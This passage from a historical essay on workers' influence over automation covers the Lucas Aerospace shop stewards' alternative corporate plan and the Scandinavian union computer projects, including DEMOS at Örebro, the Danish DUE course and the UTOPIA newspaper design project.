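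| Dismissals | Fewer caused by machines, as there are fewer machines | More, or less hiring where the law protects jobs | Fewer for each machine |
| Productivity | Slower growth, because the firm has less equipment | Small gains from each machine | Larger gains from each machine |

Counting machines can settle only part of the argument. If workplaces with representation had at least as many robots as others, simple hold-up would be an unlikely explanation. But firms might still be using robots to escape expensive labour, or cooperation might have made the robots more useful. Belloc and colleagues add that better information and training could raise the number of machines, because both make new technology more profitable.

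Productivity after a purchase is also a weak test, because both views can predict that it will be high. Findeisen and colleagues expect larger gains from each robot where councils make firms count displacement costs. But hold-up also leads firms to reject all but the most profitable machines. If workers take 40 per cent of the return and the machine has no resale value, a machine that costs 100 must return almost 167, so the few machines that firms did buy would show high returns. High returns therefore support the shared-gains view only if firms with councils also buy about as many machines as other firms, as Findeisen and colleagues report for robots in Germany.

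A sharper test would compare different kinds of machine, because hold-up depends on how much of the price the firm could not recover, while displacement costs depend on how many people lose their jobs. If an expensive, custom-built machine replaces nobody, representation makes the purchase less likely under hold-up, but displacement costs give the firm no reason to hesitate. The predictions are reversed for a standard machine that is easy to resell, replaces twenty people and saves little money.

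To tell whether new technology shares gains with workers or lets firms avoid high wages, researchers would have to look at the people affected. Firms avoiding high wages should automate the best-paid tasks first, train few of the people they replace, and do so most where local representatives can push up pay. Where representatives shape the choice, machines should more often take over work that employees don't want to do. For instance, Genz and colleagues expect councils to favour digital technology in workplaces with a lot of heavy lifting, noise or dust.

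Dismissals need to be considered together with hiring. A firm that keeps all its staff and trains them on the new machines appears to be sharing the gains. If it also stops taking on apprentices, some of the losses fall on people outside the firm, and a study that follows only existing workers will not capture those losses.

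## The Lucas Aerospace alternative plan

In economic models of hold-up and shared gains, the firm usually chooses its products, and workers bargain over machines, jobs and pay. The stewards at Lucas Aerospace also wanted a say in the products. They had skilled engineers and plenty of ideas, but no law obliged the company to listen to them. Their campaign is therefore a test of how far a workforce can get with skill, publicity and the threat of industrial action.

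### From mergers to the plan

In the 1960s Lucas Aerospace took over parts of several rivals, and a government agency, the Industrial Reorganisation Corporation, supported the mergers with grants, according to the STEPS Centre. The enlarged company then cut its workforce. Orders also fell when the government cancelled the TSR-2 military aircraft in 1965 and when Rolls-Royce, a major customer, went bankrupt in 1971. McLoughlin writes that 2,000 Lucas workers in Birmingham, Liverpool and Wolverhampton lost their jobs soon after the bankruptcy. By the mid-1970s about 5,000 of some 18,000 jobs had gone. Albury points out that the company seldom dismissed people outright. It left posts empty and paid volunteers to leave.

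Stewards from different sites began meeting in 1969. The physicist David Elliott, an unpaid adviser to the combine committee who sympathised with it, dates its founding to 1972. In *The Lucas Aerospace Workers' Campaign*, Elliott (1977) explains that each site sent one elected steward with one vote, and that the committee could only make recommendations to the stewards at each site. Counts of the sites range from 13 to 17. Brian Salisbury, a former committee member, gives 15 in an account published by MayDay Rooms. The workers it represented belonged to 13 unions and included about 2,000 engineers, designers and technicians as well as manual workers.

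The committee had some early successes. When the company locked out workers at Burnley, its largest factory, during a pay dispute in 1972, the workers occupied the building and won with help from the other sites. In 1974 the committee set up an advisory service to warn members about hazards and deskilling in new production processes. But the service could only react to what management introduced and did nothing to stop redundancies.

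The stewards went to see Tony Benn in November 1974 because the Labour government was planning to nationalise aircraft manufacturers. Salisbury recalls that they asked Benn to include Lucas Aerospace. Benn said he lacked the power, warned them to expect further cuts in military projects, and suggested they draw up their own plan. However, McLoughlin found that many of the stewards were wary of nationalisation because they blamed Labour's merger policy for the redundancies.

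The committee first wrote to universities, unions and other organisations for product ideas. Most accounts say it sent 180 letters, although Elliott says 150. Only three brought useful replies. Elliott suggested renewable energy equipment, Meredith Thring of Queen Mary College in London suggested remote-controlled tools, and Richard Fletcher of North East London Polytechnic suggested a bus that could run on roads and railways.

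The committee then sent the workforce a questionnaire asking for products that would meet a social need and that the factories could make with the skills and equipment they already had. Groups at each site worked on the proposals, and stewards asked community groups and possible customers what they needed. This produced about 150 product ideas, which the committee presented to the press in London in January 1976.

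Accounts differ on the length of the full plan. Elliott describes five documents of 200 pages each, the STEPS Centre six volumes of about 200 pages, and McLoughlin about 200 pages altogether. In a 53-page summary, the *Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee Corporate Plan* (1976), the committee said it aimed to protect jobs if the aerospace industry shrank further and to make sure that some of the new products were useful to the community at large. The stewards gave management only an outline that concentrated on 12 products, because they feared the company would take the most profitable ideas and drop the others.

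### What the company would make

The ideas covered medical equipment, transport, brakes, energy, work at sea and remote-controlled machines. Some were close to Lucas's existing business. One factory already made kidney machines, and the committee wanted to raise output by 40 per cent. Lucas also had experience with heat pumps, which can warm a house by drawing in heat from outside.

Other ideas combined existing parts in new ways. A hybrid vehicle would save fuel by using a petrol engine, running at a constant speed, to charge batteries while an electric motor turned the wheels. The road-rail bus had rubber wheels and could climb steeper slopes than an ordinary train, which would save poorer countries the cost of building level track. The committee built a prototype with the polytechnic.

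One of the products the stewards proposed was the retarder, an electromagnetic brake that slows a heavy vehicle without overheating its ordinary brakes. It is usually fitted on the shaft between the engine and the back axle. A coach crash in Yorkshire had killed 32 people in 1975, and the stewards calculated that only about 10 per cent of Britain's 75,000 buses and coaches had retarders. The Labour MP Bob Cryer read this part of the plan to Parliament in February 1979, in a debate recorded in Hansard as *Lucas Aerospace*.

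Some of the products were simple, such as the Hobcart, a vehicle engineers had designed for children with spina bifida, a spinal condition. The committee was more interested in systems that could supply a whole housing estate than in selling small windmills to well-off households. Elliott says that it expected about half the products to be profitable, while the others would meet a need but not make money under the usual accounting rules.

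Lucas was a promising place to try this. It made small batches of specialised equipment, and Albury puts its spending on research and development at a third of turnover. Many of its employees were used to turning a new design into a working product. Workers on a car assembly line would have found this harder.

### How people would do the work

New products alone would not have improved anyone's job, since a factory can make kidney machines with the same dull, closely supervised work as aircraft parts. The committee therefore included separate proposals for organising production. It wanted teams of manual workers, designers and engineers, so that the people who made a part could tell its designer what would cause trouble. Elliott admits that such teams would have cut across the boundaries between unions and pay grades, and says the committee expected to introduce them slowly and by agreement.

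The stewards also wanted more apprentices, more women in technical jobs, and retraining for manual and office staff. If orders fell before the new products were ready, people could spend the slack time on courses instead of losing their jobs.

The committee's most original proposal was for telechiric devices, machines that a person guides from a safe place. The name comes from the Greek for "distant" and "hand". The committee suggested them for mining, firefighting and repairing undersea oil rigs. A diver, for example, could control a mechanical arm from a ship instead of going down to the rig. The diver would look at the damage and decide what to do, whereas a fully automatic machine would need instructions in advance for everything it might meet on the seabed.

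Telechiric devices keep workers out of danger but still require their skill. Unlike a record-playback lathe, a telechiric device does nothing without its operator. Cooley, one of the combine's leaders, later pursued a similar idea in the project on lathes that machinists programmed themselves.

The committee did not oppose all automation, and its plan proposed completely automating some hazardous jobs. But Elliott says that the plan deliberately favoured products that needed a lot of skilled labour, to reduce unemployment. That made the plan more expensive, because such products need buyers who will pay for many hours of skilled work.

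### Converting arms factories

The plan became well known partly because it seemed to solve a problem for the peace movement. Most of the unions in the combine supported cuts in defence spending, but these cuts could put their own members out of work. If Lucas had civilian products ready for its workers and factories to make, an approach known as defence conversion, its employees could support disarmament without supporting the loss of their own jobs. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament took up the idea, and stewards at other arms manufacturers, including Vickers and the British Aircraft Corporation, worked on plans too. Engineers at today's technology companies who object to military contracts face a similar question about what they would build instead.

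The stewards also argued that conversion need not cost the state much more. The government already paid for weapons, and it could spend some of that money on medical equipment or public transport. If it let a factory close, it would pay unemployment benefit and lose tax revenue. In the 1980s consultants for the Greater London Enterprise Board, a public body that invested in firms, estimated that it cost between £3,624 and £5,234 a year to support a job, depending on how much of the investment the board had to write off. Keeping someone unemployed cost the government between £5,000 and £7,000. The saving depends on the person otherwise being out of work and the new job not replacing one elsewhere.

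In 1977 Les Huckfield, a junior industry minister, warned that former arms workers might take sales from people who already made civilian goods. He also thought that military research helped the civil aircraft industry, and that arms exports, worth about £850 million a year, depended on British forces buying the same equipment. Grahame Thompson, reviewing a book on the plan for the magazine *Marxism Today*, asked why weapons for national defence were not socially useful too.

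The government's defence review planned to cut about 10,000 aerospace jobs between 1975 and 1980, only 4 per cent of the total. Lucas's managers said the cuts had hardly affected the company and expected £200 million of military orders over the next decade. The stewards were therefore probably wrong to expect defence cuts to be the main threat, but they were right that their jobs were not safe. Two years after the plan, Lucas announced that it would close its sites in Liverpool, Bradford and Coventry. A union report later blamed the company for moving production abroad and noted that an associated company in Germany was doing well with the kind of fuel equipment made in Liverpool.

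### How the company, ministers and unions responded

Management replied in April 1976 that Lucas would concentrate on aerospace and defence, that both civil and military aircraft were useful to society, and that local managers and elected representatives at each site could discuss some of the ideas. It sent the reply to individual union officials instead of the combine committee. The stewards took this as an attempt to divide them, since no single site could make most of the products. By the end of the year the company had refused to recognise the committee. The stewards' newspaper accused the company of helping a rival combine to meet on its premises.

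Burnley was the exception. In July 1976 more than 200 Lucas workers attended a meeting there about the plan, and several local managers said privately that Lucas should have looked for new products long ago. That September the managers agreed to a heat pump programme, and in January 1977 they agreed to two prototypes that ran on natural gas. Engineers later tested them in council houses in Milton Keynes.

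The stewards next turned to the government, but Eric Varley had replaced Benn as industry secretary in 1975. When they wrote to Varley in October 1976, the minister of state, Gerald Kaufman, told them to go through "the accepted trade union machinery". Kaufman doubted that workers could run industry and later mocked Benn's enthusiasm for shop stewards. Huckfield praised their work but gave the same advice.

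Ministers had one tool that might have helped, Labour's planning agreements, which were voluntary contracts under which a company discussed its plans with the government and the unions in return for support. According to Hansard (1978), Kaufman told the Commons in July 1978 that the government would welcome such an agreement with Lucas, but that the combine's plan was a matter for the unions and management. Talks with Lucas were still going on in February 1979, without the unions.

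The advice to use official channels did not help much, because the unions were divided too. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, encouraged the stewards at first but withdrew after a union with members at Lucas complained that the TUC was interfering. TASS, which represented technical staff, put parts of the plan into its 1976 pay claim and raised the plan with other unions. But its general secretary later sent out a circular saying that the plan was not TASS policy.

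Ministers left the matter to the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, which spoke for the main unions in the industry. The combine applied to it for recognition in April 1978, but the Confederation replied that its constitution had no provision for combine committees. The Confederation did set up a working party on the threatened sites that included some of the combine's members. Kaufman promised to call a meeting of the government, management and unions if the Confederation asked for one, as Hansard (1978) also records, but the combine could not ask for it directly.

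Meanwhile the government was negotiating with the company, and in June 1978 it agreed to give Lucas about £8 million, including the cost of new factories at Huyton, near Liverpool, and in Bradford. Huyton would provide at least 500 jobs and Bradford at least 400, but the old factories would close, and Huckfield acknowledged that there would be fewer jobs overall. The Confederation welcomed the Huyton factory and believed its talks with the company had helped. The combine had no part in the negotiations. Its secretary, Ernie Scarbrow, suspected that the company had cleared the Liverpool closure with the government in advance. A former head of the industry department had also joined the company's board, although an official committee had approved the appointment.

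The working party proposed eight products for the sites at risk. It also challenged the company's figures, estimating that new equipment for the Coventry foundry would cost £200,000 rather than the company's figure of £500,000. Managers at some sites had told staff not to give the working party any information.

Kaufman, the company and the Confederation finally met on 14 February 1979. The agreement (Hansard, 1979) allowed Lucas to close the old Liverpool and Bradford factories on its own timetable and to start building the new ones at once. The figure for jobs at Huyton rose to 800. Labour lost the general election in May, and in July the new Conservative government said in a written answer (Hansard, 1979) that it would do nothing to prevent the closures.

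These decisions had ordinary explanations. Companies rarely let employees choose their products, ministers preferred to deal with official unions, and the unions did not want an unofficial body to bypass them in bargaining. Because of these decisions, nobody with the power to act on the plan had to discuss it with the people who wrote it. Managers first debated it with them in a television studio, three years after the launch.

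### Would the products have sold?

Huckfield thought moving from military to civilian work on a large scale would take about five years. A firm would need to win customers in markets with established competitors, which could take years of heavy investment and a lot of government money. Thompson added that the combine had too many products and no national strategy for making and selling them. He pointed out that a working prototype did not prove a product would make money.

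The committee expected Lucas to stay in aerospace and wanted it to bring in new products gradually. It expected the health service, local councils and transport authorities to buy many of them. It left marketing to the company, partly because most of its members did not think that markets met people's needs fairly. This division of work was reasonable if management cooperated, but it left the stewards with little answer when management said that nobody would buy the goods.

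The stewards could do market research when they had to. In 1975 Lucas wanted to stop making industrial ball screws, which control the movement of machine tools, at its Hemel Hempstead factory, saying sales had fallen. The stewards replied with a 40-page report that put the total market at £60 million, described year-old orders that nobody had acknowledged, and forecast that sales would reach £4 million by 1978. They knew this product, its customers and the firm's mistakes, which was not true of hydrogen fuel cells.

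The five-year estimate is a stronger objection to the committee's tactics than to its products. If Lucas had accepted the plan in January 1976, new large-scale production might have begun in 1981, too late for the factories that closed. This was also a reason to start early, but the stewards mostly planned to wait. Elliott explains that they expected wide support only when redundancies were close, so they published the plan in advance and meant to press for it when the threat came. By then, most of the products would have come too late to save jobs.

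They also offered many products at once, and the 12 on management's list needed several sites to cooperate, so that the company could not favour one factory and set the others against it. The drawback was that Burnley could build two prototype heat pumps by itself, but full production would have needed other sites, including the electronics factory in Birmingham, and the company did not bring them in.

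The Labour MP Sydney Tierney said in February 1979 that MPs had suggested a feasibility study three and a half years earlier and that ministers had not organised one. A study would have been a cheap way to find out which products could make money. The government did find £8 million for new factories under the company's own plans. That might not have been enough to develop even a few of the alternative products, but the decision to spend it this way was not a judgement on their commercial prospects.

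### What changed at Lucas Aerospace

The clearest effects were on jobs. At Hemel Hempstead, the company dropped its plan for 480 redundancies after the stewards' report, an overtime ban and a threat to occupy the factory, and nobody lost a job. In February 1977 Lucas announced 1,100 redundancies across several sites. Workers banned overtime and refused to move some parts, and by November the redundancies had not taken place.

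Later results were worse. Albury reports that Lucas threatened to cut 2,000 jobs on Merseyside in 1978 and that 1,500 were lost. He credits government investment, not alternative products, with saving the rest. By 1979 the company planned to close the ball screw operation at Hemel Hempstead as well, so the victory there had lasted about four years.

It is hard to say how much the plan contributed to this. The most successful actions relied on overtime bans and threats of occupation, which stewards at other companies also used without any plan for new products. The plan did bring publicity, and a dozen or so MPs and ministers attended a meeting about Lucas at the House of Commons in March 1977. Lucas depended on government orders, so it had reason to avoid bad press. Albury, a critic, thinks the plan may have distracted the stewards, because their earlier militancy over health and safety declined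 and pay at Lucas was only about average. Falling employment could have weakened the stewards just as much.

The plan changed the other decisions very little. It was mainly about which products to make, and local management agreed to develop only the two heat pump prototypes at Burnley, which did not enter the company's normal production. The proposals about how people would work had even less effect, since Lucas did not reorganise work around teams of designers and manual workers. Lucas also did not adopt telechiric devices, and the plan did not alter its choices about what to automate.

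The stewards had the engineering knowledge that critics of workforce voice often say workers lack. They had support in Parliament and admirers abroad, but they could not make the company negotiate about products. They could stop production to defend jobs, since that was a familiar kind of dispute, but they never called a strike to make Lucas build a heat pump. They had no legal right to negotiate over products and no minister willing to intervene, so the decision stayed with management.

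### Technology Networks and later products

In 1977 the combine set up the Centre for Alternative Industrial and Technological Systems at North East London Polytechnic to build prototypes and help workers at other companies. The road-rail bus toured factories and shopping centres with other inventions on board. Lucas effectively sacked Cooley in 1981. That year he received the Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel Prize, and gave the money to the combine.

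Labour had won control of the Greater London Council in 1981 with a promise to support ideas like those at Lucas. The council's enterprise board had about £32 million a year to invest, and Cooley became its technology director. The board spent £4 million on five Technology Networks, workshops where Londoners could use machine tools and get help from technicians. Two served particular parts of the city, and the others specialised in energy, transport and new technology. Anyone could walk in with an idea. The networks kept a "product bank" of designs that firms could license, with royalties to help pay for the workshops.

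The networks tested the plan's ideas without a hostile employer and ran into many of the difficulties Huckfield had described. The STEPS Centre reports that many promising prototypes needed more money than the board could invest, and that banks were either uninterested or unwilling to finance production in London. Manufacturers in Germany and Italy took on an electric bicycle. Engineers designed a controller that reduced the energy use of large refrigerators, but refrigerator manufacturers resisted selling it because it would have cut their income from maintenance contracts.

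The energy network found that the technology for heating homes efficiently already existed, but that poor tenants lacked the money and political support to get it installed. So it turned to energy surveys, advice and a campaign called Right to Warmth. Board members wanted the networks to develop and sell products faster, while many of the staff thought the networks' purpose was to involve local people. Pam Linn, who worked in one of the networks, complained that the skilled trade-union men in charge often put women off, including those with technical qualifications.

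The Conservative government abolished the Greater London Council in 1986, and most of the workshops closed or became more commercial. An offshoot called the Technology Exchange, which matched inventions with firms that wanted them, lasted until 2002. Brian Padgett, who worked there, thought the Lucas plan had failed because it depended on a single unsympathetic company to take up a wide range of products.

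Other manufacturers later made many of the products the stewards had proposed. Salisbury points out that most vehicle makers now produce hybrid power units and that wind turbines supply much of Britain's electricity. This supports the stewards' judgement about what people would eventually need, but it does not show that Lucas could have made money from the products in the 1970s or that later manufacturers got the ideas from Lucas. Retarders were already on sale when the stewards recommended them, and wind power had supporters elsewhere. The stewards' proposals for teams and retraining did not spread with the products, and a car company can build hybrid engines without bringing its designers and assembly workers closer together.

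## Union computer projects and technology agreements in Scandinavia

The stewards at Lucas Aerospace understood their company's technology but could not make managers negotiate about it. In Scandinavia around 1970, metalworkers' unions were large, bargained nationally and often had a friendly government, but few of their members understood the computer systems that managers were buying to plan and time their work. From 1971, unions in Norway, Sweden and Denmark brought in researchers to help, and during the same decade they won new rights to information and negotiation.

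Until then the unions had mostly left decisions about machinery to employers. In *Users and computers*, the Danish computer scientist Kyng (1996) writes that the unions expected conflict over wages and hours, but assumed that production technology had one best solution, which management could find. Shop-floor workers were less content, and miners in northern Sweden went on strike without their union's approval.

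Unions were worried about skills and health, and employers had trouble keeping staff and maintaining quality, so they ran joint experiments in teamwork and more varied jobs. Pelle Ehn, a Swedish researcher who worked on several of the union projects, writes in *Scandinavian Design* that local managers controlled most of the Swedish experiments. In 1975 the Swedish employers' confederation started its own programme, which redesigned production lines for small groups but left decisions above the shop floor to managers. The same year LO, the Swedish trade union confederation, argued that workers needed their own knowledge of planning and computers to negotiate about them.

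### The Iron and Metal project

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union had already decided at its 1970 annual meeting to start its own research. It worked with Kristen Nygaard, a mathematician who had helped to invent the programming language Simula. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011), a history of the Nordic labour movement and computers, describes Nygaard as a former liberal and defence researcher whom the social movements of the 1960s had drawn to the left. Nygaard and a colleague, Olav Terje Bergo, wanted to study planning and data processing from the employees' side.

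Under the original, conventional plan, two researchers and two members of the union's national staff would study two or three computer-based planning systems, survey the union's goals, and draw up a list of demands, with union branches at four workplaces as reference groups. But the union's people could not apply the findings in the factories. Ehn explains that the researchers had copied a method from management consultants, whose clients already know what they want and have discussed for decades how to get it, whereas the unions had no agreed goals for computers.

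The researchers therefore let the branches choose the problems and offered them help. Members formed investigation groups, which met for two or three hours at least twice a week and did homework in between. They began with a problem that everyone in the workplace knew, and learned about computers when they needed to. One group evaluated its company's planning systems, including one still in development. Others reviewed how employees had taken part in planning a new plant, proposed a different layout of work on a main assembly line, and drafted a policy programme for their branch.

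With this change, the project's main result became what the branches did, and the textbooks and training courses it produced could support members elsewhere. One of the participating branches was at the Kongsberg weapons plant, where Noble later found machine operators editing their own programs. However, a branch still needed management's consent to reorganise an assembly line, and could hardly judge a planning system if managers withheld the documents. The project's best-known result, a series of data agreements, dealt mainly with access to information.

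### What the agreements and laws allowed

The first data agreement, early in 1974, was a local one. In April 1975 the Norwegian union and employers' federations signed a national agreement, and many more local ones followed. Under the national agreement, managers had to tell shop stewards about new computer systems as early as possible, in language that non-specialists could understand, and let them see the hardware and software documentation. The agreement also introduced the data steward, a shop steward elected by union members to deal with computer systems.

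A data steward could learn from the documents that a production system would record each worker's times, and object before the company switched it on. But managers could make a decision before hearing the stewards' views, as long as they heard them before putting it into effect. Norway's Work Environment Act of 1977 went further by giving workers the right to stop production that endangered their health. For planning systems, according to Bjerknes and Bratteteig, the act provided for information, training and participation in design.

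Sweden's parliament passed the codetermination act in 1976, and it took effect in January 1977. Employers had to negotiate with the local union before making major changes in production, and unions could start negotiations on any production issue and see the documents that management relied on. The prime minister, Olof Palme, called it the greatest reform since universal suffrage. Yet if the talks failed, the employer decided alone. The act therefore gave unions strong consultation rights but, despite its name, not the codetermination that German works councils have over monitoring equipment.

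Under the Swedish act, unions could negotiate an agreement on how the employer managed and assigned work. If the two sides later disagreed about what it meant, the union's interpretation applied until talks settled the dispute. For example, if an agreement banned the timing of individual workers and a company said that its new program timed only the machines, the union could hold up the program by insisting that it timed people too. Unions had this power only where such an agreement had been signed. The public sector got a national one in 1978, but private industry got one only in 1982, when the unions' campaign for workplace democracy had lost much of its force.

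In Denmark, a national agreement between unions and employers set up joint committees. Kraft and Bansler (1992) write in *The Collective Resource Approach* that employers had to notify these committees of technological changes and listen to their response, but could then introduce whatever they chose. In *Creating conditions for participation*, Susanne Bødker (1994) describes committees that had to agree on general guidelines for technology. This gave employees some influence over the principles, but no veto over a particular system.

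| Rule | What unions could discuss | What they could delay | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian data agreement, 1975 | Computer systems and their documentation | Little beyond the time needed to inform stewards | Nothing |
| Norwegian Work Environment Act, 1977 | Planning systems and changes to them | Little, unless health was at risk | Production dangerous to health |
| Swedish codetermination act, 1976 | Any production issue | Major changes, until talks ended; disputed matters under a codetermination agreement, until talks settled them | Nothing, if talks failed |
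| Danish joint committees | Planned changes and general guidelines | Little, although either side could call in a mediator | Nothing |

Göransdotter (2024), a design historian, emphasises that the Swedish law made unions, managers and computer developers negotiate over how to design new systems. But the unions had few ways to put pressure on an employer who refused to compromise. Kraft and Bansler point out that Scandinavian labour agreements banned strikes while they were in force. At Lucas, by contrast, stewards had saved jobs with overtime bans and threats of occupation.

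### The locomotive repair shop in Örebro

The Swedish project DEMOS, whose name stood for democratic planning and control in working life, ran from 1975 to 1979. LO supported it, and the Swedish Center for Working Life, a state research institute, carried it out. Employers helped pay for this research on behalf of unions through a tax on their wage bills, which financed the institute. Carlsson, Ehn and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Planning and control from the perspective of labour* that the project aimed to study company planning with local union groups and to develop research methods that served employees' interests. The team included specialists in computing, sociology, economics and engineering, and worked with unions at a daily newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro.

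In 1974 the state railway told the union that it would introduce a computer-based planning system, ISA-KLAR, in its repair shops. The union at Örebro had recently got rid of piecework, under which workers earn more for each job they complete, and managers hoped the system would give them a new way to direct work. Project groups interviewed repairers about their jobs, split each job into small steps, and combined these steps with a database of standard times from several large companies. The computer could tell a repairer which tools to fetch, when to crawl into position under a carriage, and when to remove each pin, washer and bolt.

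Each of management's project groups had at least one union representative, but after two years the union was unhappy with how little information and influence it had. In March 1976 it set up its own investigation group of 14 people and asked the DEMOS researchers to check the computer's timings. The group and the researchers agreed that the timings mattered less than the threat to the repairers' skills, and the group decided to examine how the shop planned its work.

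It reported that monthly wages had improved solidarity, job satisfaction and the quality of repairs. Work arrived unevenly, and people wasted time looking for tools and spare parts. Timing each step of the work by computer would not have solved either problem. The union asked management to improve planning and supplies before discussing time measurement. Managers and their consultants continued to develop ISA-KLAR instead, and the project groups never discussed how the shop should plan its work in future.

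The union then demanded that the railway stop the system until the two sides had agreed on rules for its design and use. The national union backed the demand, and management officially accepted it. Management also appointed two planning groups, each with two repairers, a supervisor and a production technician, to try out another way of planning. In practice the repairers did most of the design, and a technical specialist made only small adjustments. They proposed that everyone should learn every task, from taking an engine apart to putting it back together, and that teams should plan their own work.

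In May 1978 the union turned these ideas into demands for local agreements. It wanted no measurement of individuals or groups, no incentive pay, and no reduction in the need for skilled repairers. It also wanted to negotiate the aims of future projects before work began, approve the design methods, and carry out its own investigation, with the cost counted as part of the investment. Ehn cites a 1988 report on the railway that credits the resulting agreement with opening a dialogue. By then the repair shop had a new managing director, whose ideas about efficient organisation largely matched the union's.

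Örebro is good evidence that independent expertise mattered, because the same union had spent two years in management's project groups with little effect. The investigation led the union to look beyond the timings and gave it an alternative plan. The union also gained at least a pause in the introduction of automated planning, and whether to introduce it was a more fundamental decision than how to use it. Legal rights cannot explain why the investigation began, because the codetermination act was not yet in force, though they later helped the union seek agreements. But this union was already strong enough to have ended piecework, and a less sympathetic director might have returned to detailed control.

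### A week's course for Danish union members

The Danish project DUE (democracy, development and data processing) ran from 1977 to 1980. Its researchers wanted to help unions influence the use of computers and to change how universities taught the design of computer systems. Kyng, quoted in Bansler and Kraft's *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order* (1994), recalled that the state's Council of Technology disliked paying for a project with unions, but gave way after the Danish union confederation told it unofficially that a refusal would change the council's membership.

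DUE included three case studies with local unions. *Participatory Design Projects* (Clement, Griffiths and van den Besselaar, 1992), a review of ten projects from several countries, describes one of these case studies. Management let the group working on it meet at the workplace only after the union applied pressure. Finn Kensing, one of the researchers, found that many workers thought they knew nothing about technology and had to get all their information from managers. He argued that the group should also collect what workers had learned from doing their jobs. The group got on well with the local union but never gained the national union's trust.

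The project's most lasting product was a one-week course for shop stewards and other interested members. They studied computer systems, technology agreements and cases from other companies, and planned action for their own workplaces. Kyng says between 300 and 500 people took the course each year for 13 years. That makes roughly 4,000 to 6,500 people, or fewer than one in 200 of the Danish confederation's members, whom Kraft and Bansler put at 1.4 million. The course could train a steward in many of the larger workplaces, but it could not provide a research team like the one at Örebro.

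### What local unions could not change

Ehn admits that the Iron and Metal project, DEMOS and similar projects had less effect than the researchers had hoped. Unions had limited influence over how a company introduced a system, trained people and organised their work. The researchers had underestimated the employers' advantage in power and resources, and the systems on sale often ruled out what the unions wanted. In a 1980 research programme quoted by Lundin, members of the same circle called existing production technology an increasingly "insurmountable barrier" to union demands for good jobs.

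Ehn also uses a distinction by the Swedish researcher Åke Sandberg to explain why ordinary bargaining worked badly. In pay talks, unions can ask for a certain percentage, and the talks end after a short time. But designing a computer system can take years. Union members may not know what to ask for until they have studied the plans, and a demand for interesting work is hard to express as a number. By the time they have a clear demand, the company may have signed the contract for the system.

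Kraft and Bansler go further and argue that the union projects had no major effect on everyday practice in Scandinavian workplaces. They draw partly on Danish researchers who found in four case studies that local unions were mostly on the defensive. The unions concentrated on job numbers, tried to slow new technology down, and often felt powerless. Other Danish work they cite found that unions lacked time and knowledge, entered the process too late, and relied on one or two enthusiasts. Clement and colleagues likewise found that projects seldom continued on their own, and that researchers had started almost all of them.

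Kraft and Bansler think the national unions had reason to hold back, because a local union with its own investigators might upset the national unions' long-standing cooperation with employers. This helps explain why the Danish project had so little contact with union headquarters. The explanation fits Örebro less well, since the national union there supported the demand to stop the system.

In reply, Kyng argued that there was no point in adding workers to design methods that served managers' goals. He said the researchers first had to establish that technology was a subject for negotiation and give unions the agreements, courses and methods to negotiate about it. He also pointed out that he and Ehn had warned in a 1987 book chapter that a local union "cannot really compete with management". Bansler and Kraft answered that, just before that warning, the two had called the strategy "workable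 and most useful".

Both descriptions can be accurate, since a method may work where researchers spend years with one branch and still be too expensive for most others. Kyng's strongest evidence is that, as Bjerknes and Bratteteig noted in 1994, all the early projects had contributed to laws and agreements that still regulated computers at work. But *Bargaining and Participation in Norway* describes how the country's participation laws stayed in place while their purpose shifted from democracy to productivity. Kyng's evidence also does not show that many firms bought different systems as a result.

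The researchers largely conceded that suppliers had not changed their designs. A union branch with good advice and a sympathetic manager could keep a system out or limit its use, but no supplier sold a better one. Some of the researchers therefore started UTOPIA with the Nordic graphic workers' union in 1981, to design new newspaper software instead of resisting what suppliers offered.

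## The UTOPIA project and the design of newspaper software

Before computers took over newspaper layout, making up a page was skilled handwork. Printers assembled each page from lead type. Phototypesetting replaced the lead with text on photographic paper, which make-up staff cut into columns with a knife and pasted onto a page-sized sheet with the headlines and pictures. An assistant editor sketched the page, but the graphic workers settled the exact layout. Andersen's *UTOPIA and the Metainterface* describes how new computer equipment let the assistant editor place text and pictures directly. Many graphic workers were left with jobs that no longer used their training, and employers eventually dismissed many of them.

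Outright resistance had a poor record. Andersen cites the *Washington Post*, where pressmen smashed new presses in 1975, and Rupert Murdoch, who built a British plant that could print newspapers without skilled print workers. The electricians' union agreed to supply the staff, and a new law prevented other unions from picketing in support.

From 1981 the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union designed its own system with some of the DEMOS researchers. Lundin writes that they called this an "offensive" strategy, in contrast to the laws and agreements unions had used to try to limit the damage from employers' technology. The name UTOPIA came from the Scandinavian words for training, technology and products from the perspective of the quality of work.

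About 15 people took part, including five members of the union. Most of the money came from the Swedish Center for Working Life and the state's National Board for Technical Development. The project also worked with Liber, a state-owned publisher and computer supplier that was developing a text and image processing system called TIPS. The newspapers involved were *Aftonbladet*, a Social Democratic paper in Stockholm, and *Information*, a staff-owned Danish paper. Lundin doubts that the project would have happened without these sympathetic institutions. The stewards at Lucas Aerospace never had a manufacturer willing to work with them, but UTOPIA had one while the product was still in development.

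### From interviews to cardboard computers

The researchers began with the usual methods, interviewing graphic workers and drawing diagrams of how information moved through their work. Ehn, who led the project, admits that this was not very successful. He compares the workers' explanations to knowing the height of Mont Blanc, which is little help in climbing it. A typographer could explain that the body text went down before the headline, but not how to handle the knife or what made a page look balanced.

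The group then spent much more time learning about each other's trades. Researchers and graphic workers visited newspapers with different generations of equipment together, and also went to suppliers, trade shows and research laboratories. The graphic workers learned what computers could and could not do, and the researchers learned enough about page make-up to ask better questions.

From 1982 the UTOPIA group used mock-ups, full-size imitations of equipment that did not yet exist or that the group could not afford. In their 2000 talk *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues list wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus. Sequences of colour slides stood in for the changing screen. A typographer could make up a page with this equipment, showing the researchers what "cropping a picture" involved while explaining it. If the arrangement got in the way, the group could change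 it before anyone had written a program.

They could also try out prototypes of some of the tools on a graphics workstation and use waxed cards to model how a newspaper might divide up the work. The group based its requirements on what it learned in these sessions and published them in 1983.

Ehn and Kyng explained the thinking behind this method in *A Tool Perspective on Design of Interactive Computer Support for Skilled Workers*. Designers usually started with the flow of data and treated people as one component of the system. Ehn and Kyng wanted them to start with the work itself and design software as a tool for a skilled person who stayed in control. Rosenbrock's team in Manchester was applying a similar idea to lathes at about the same time.

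### A screen wide enough for two pages

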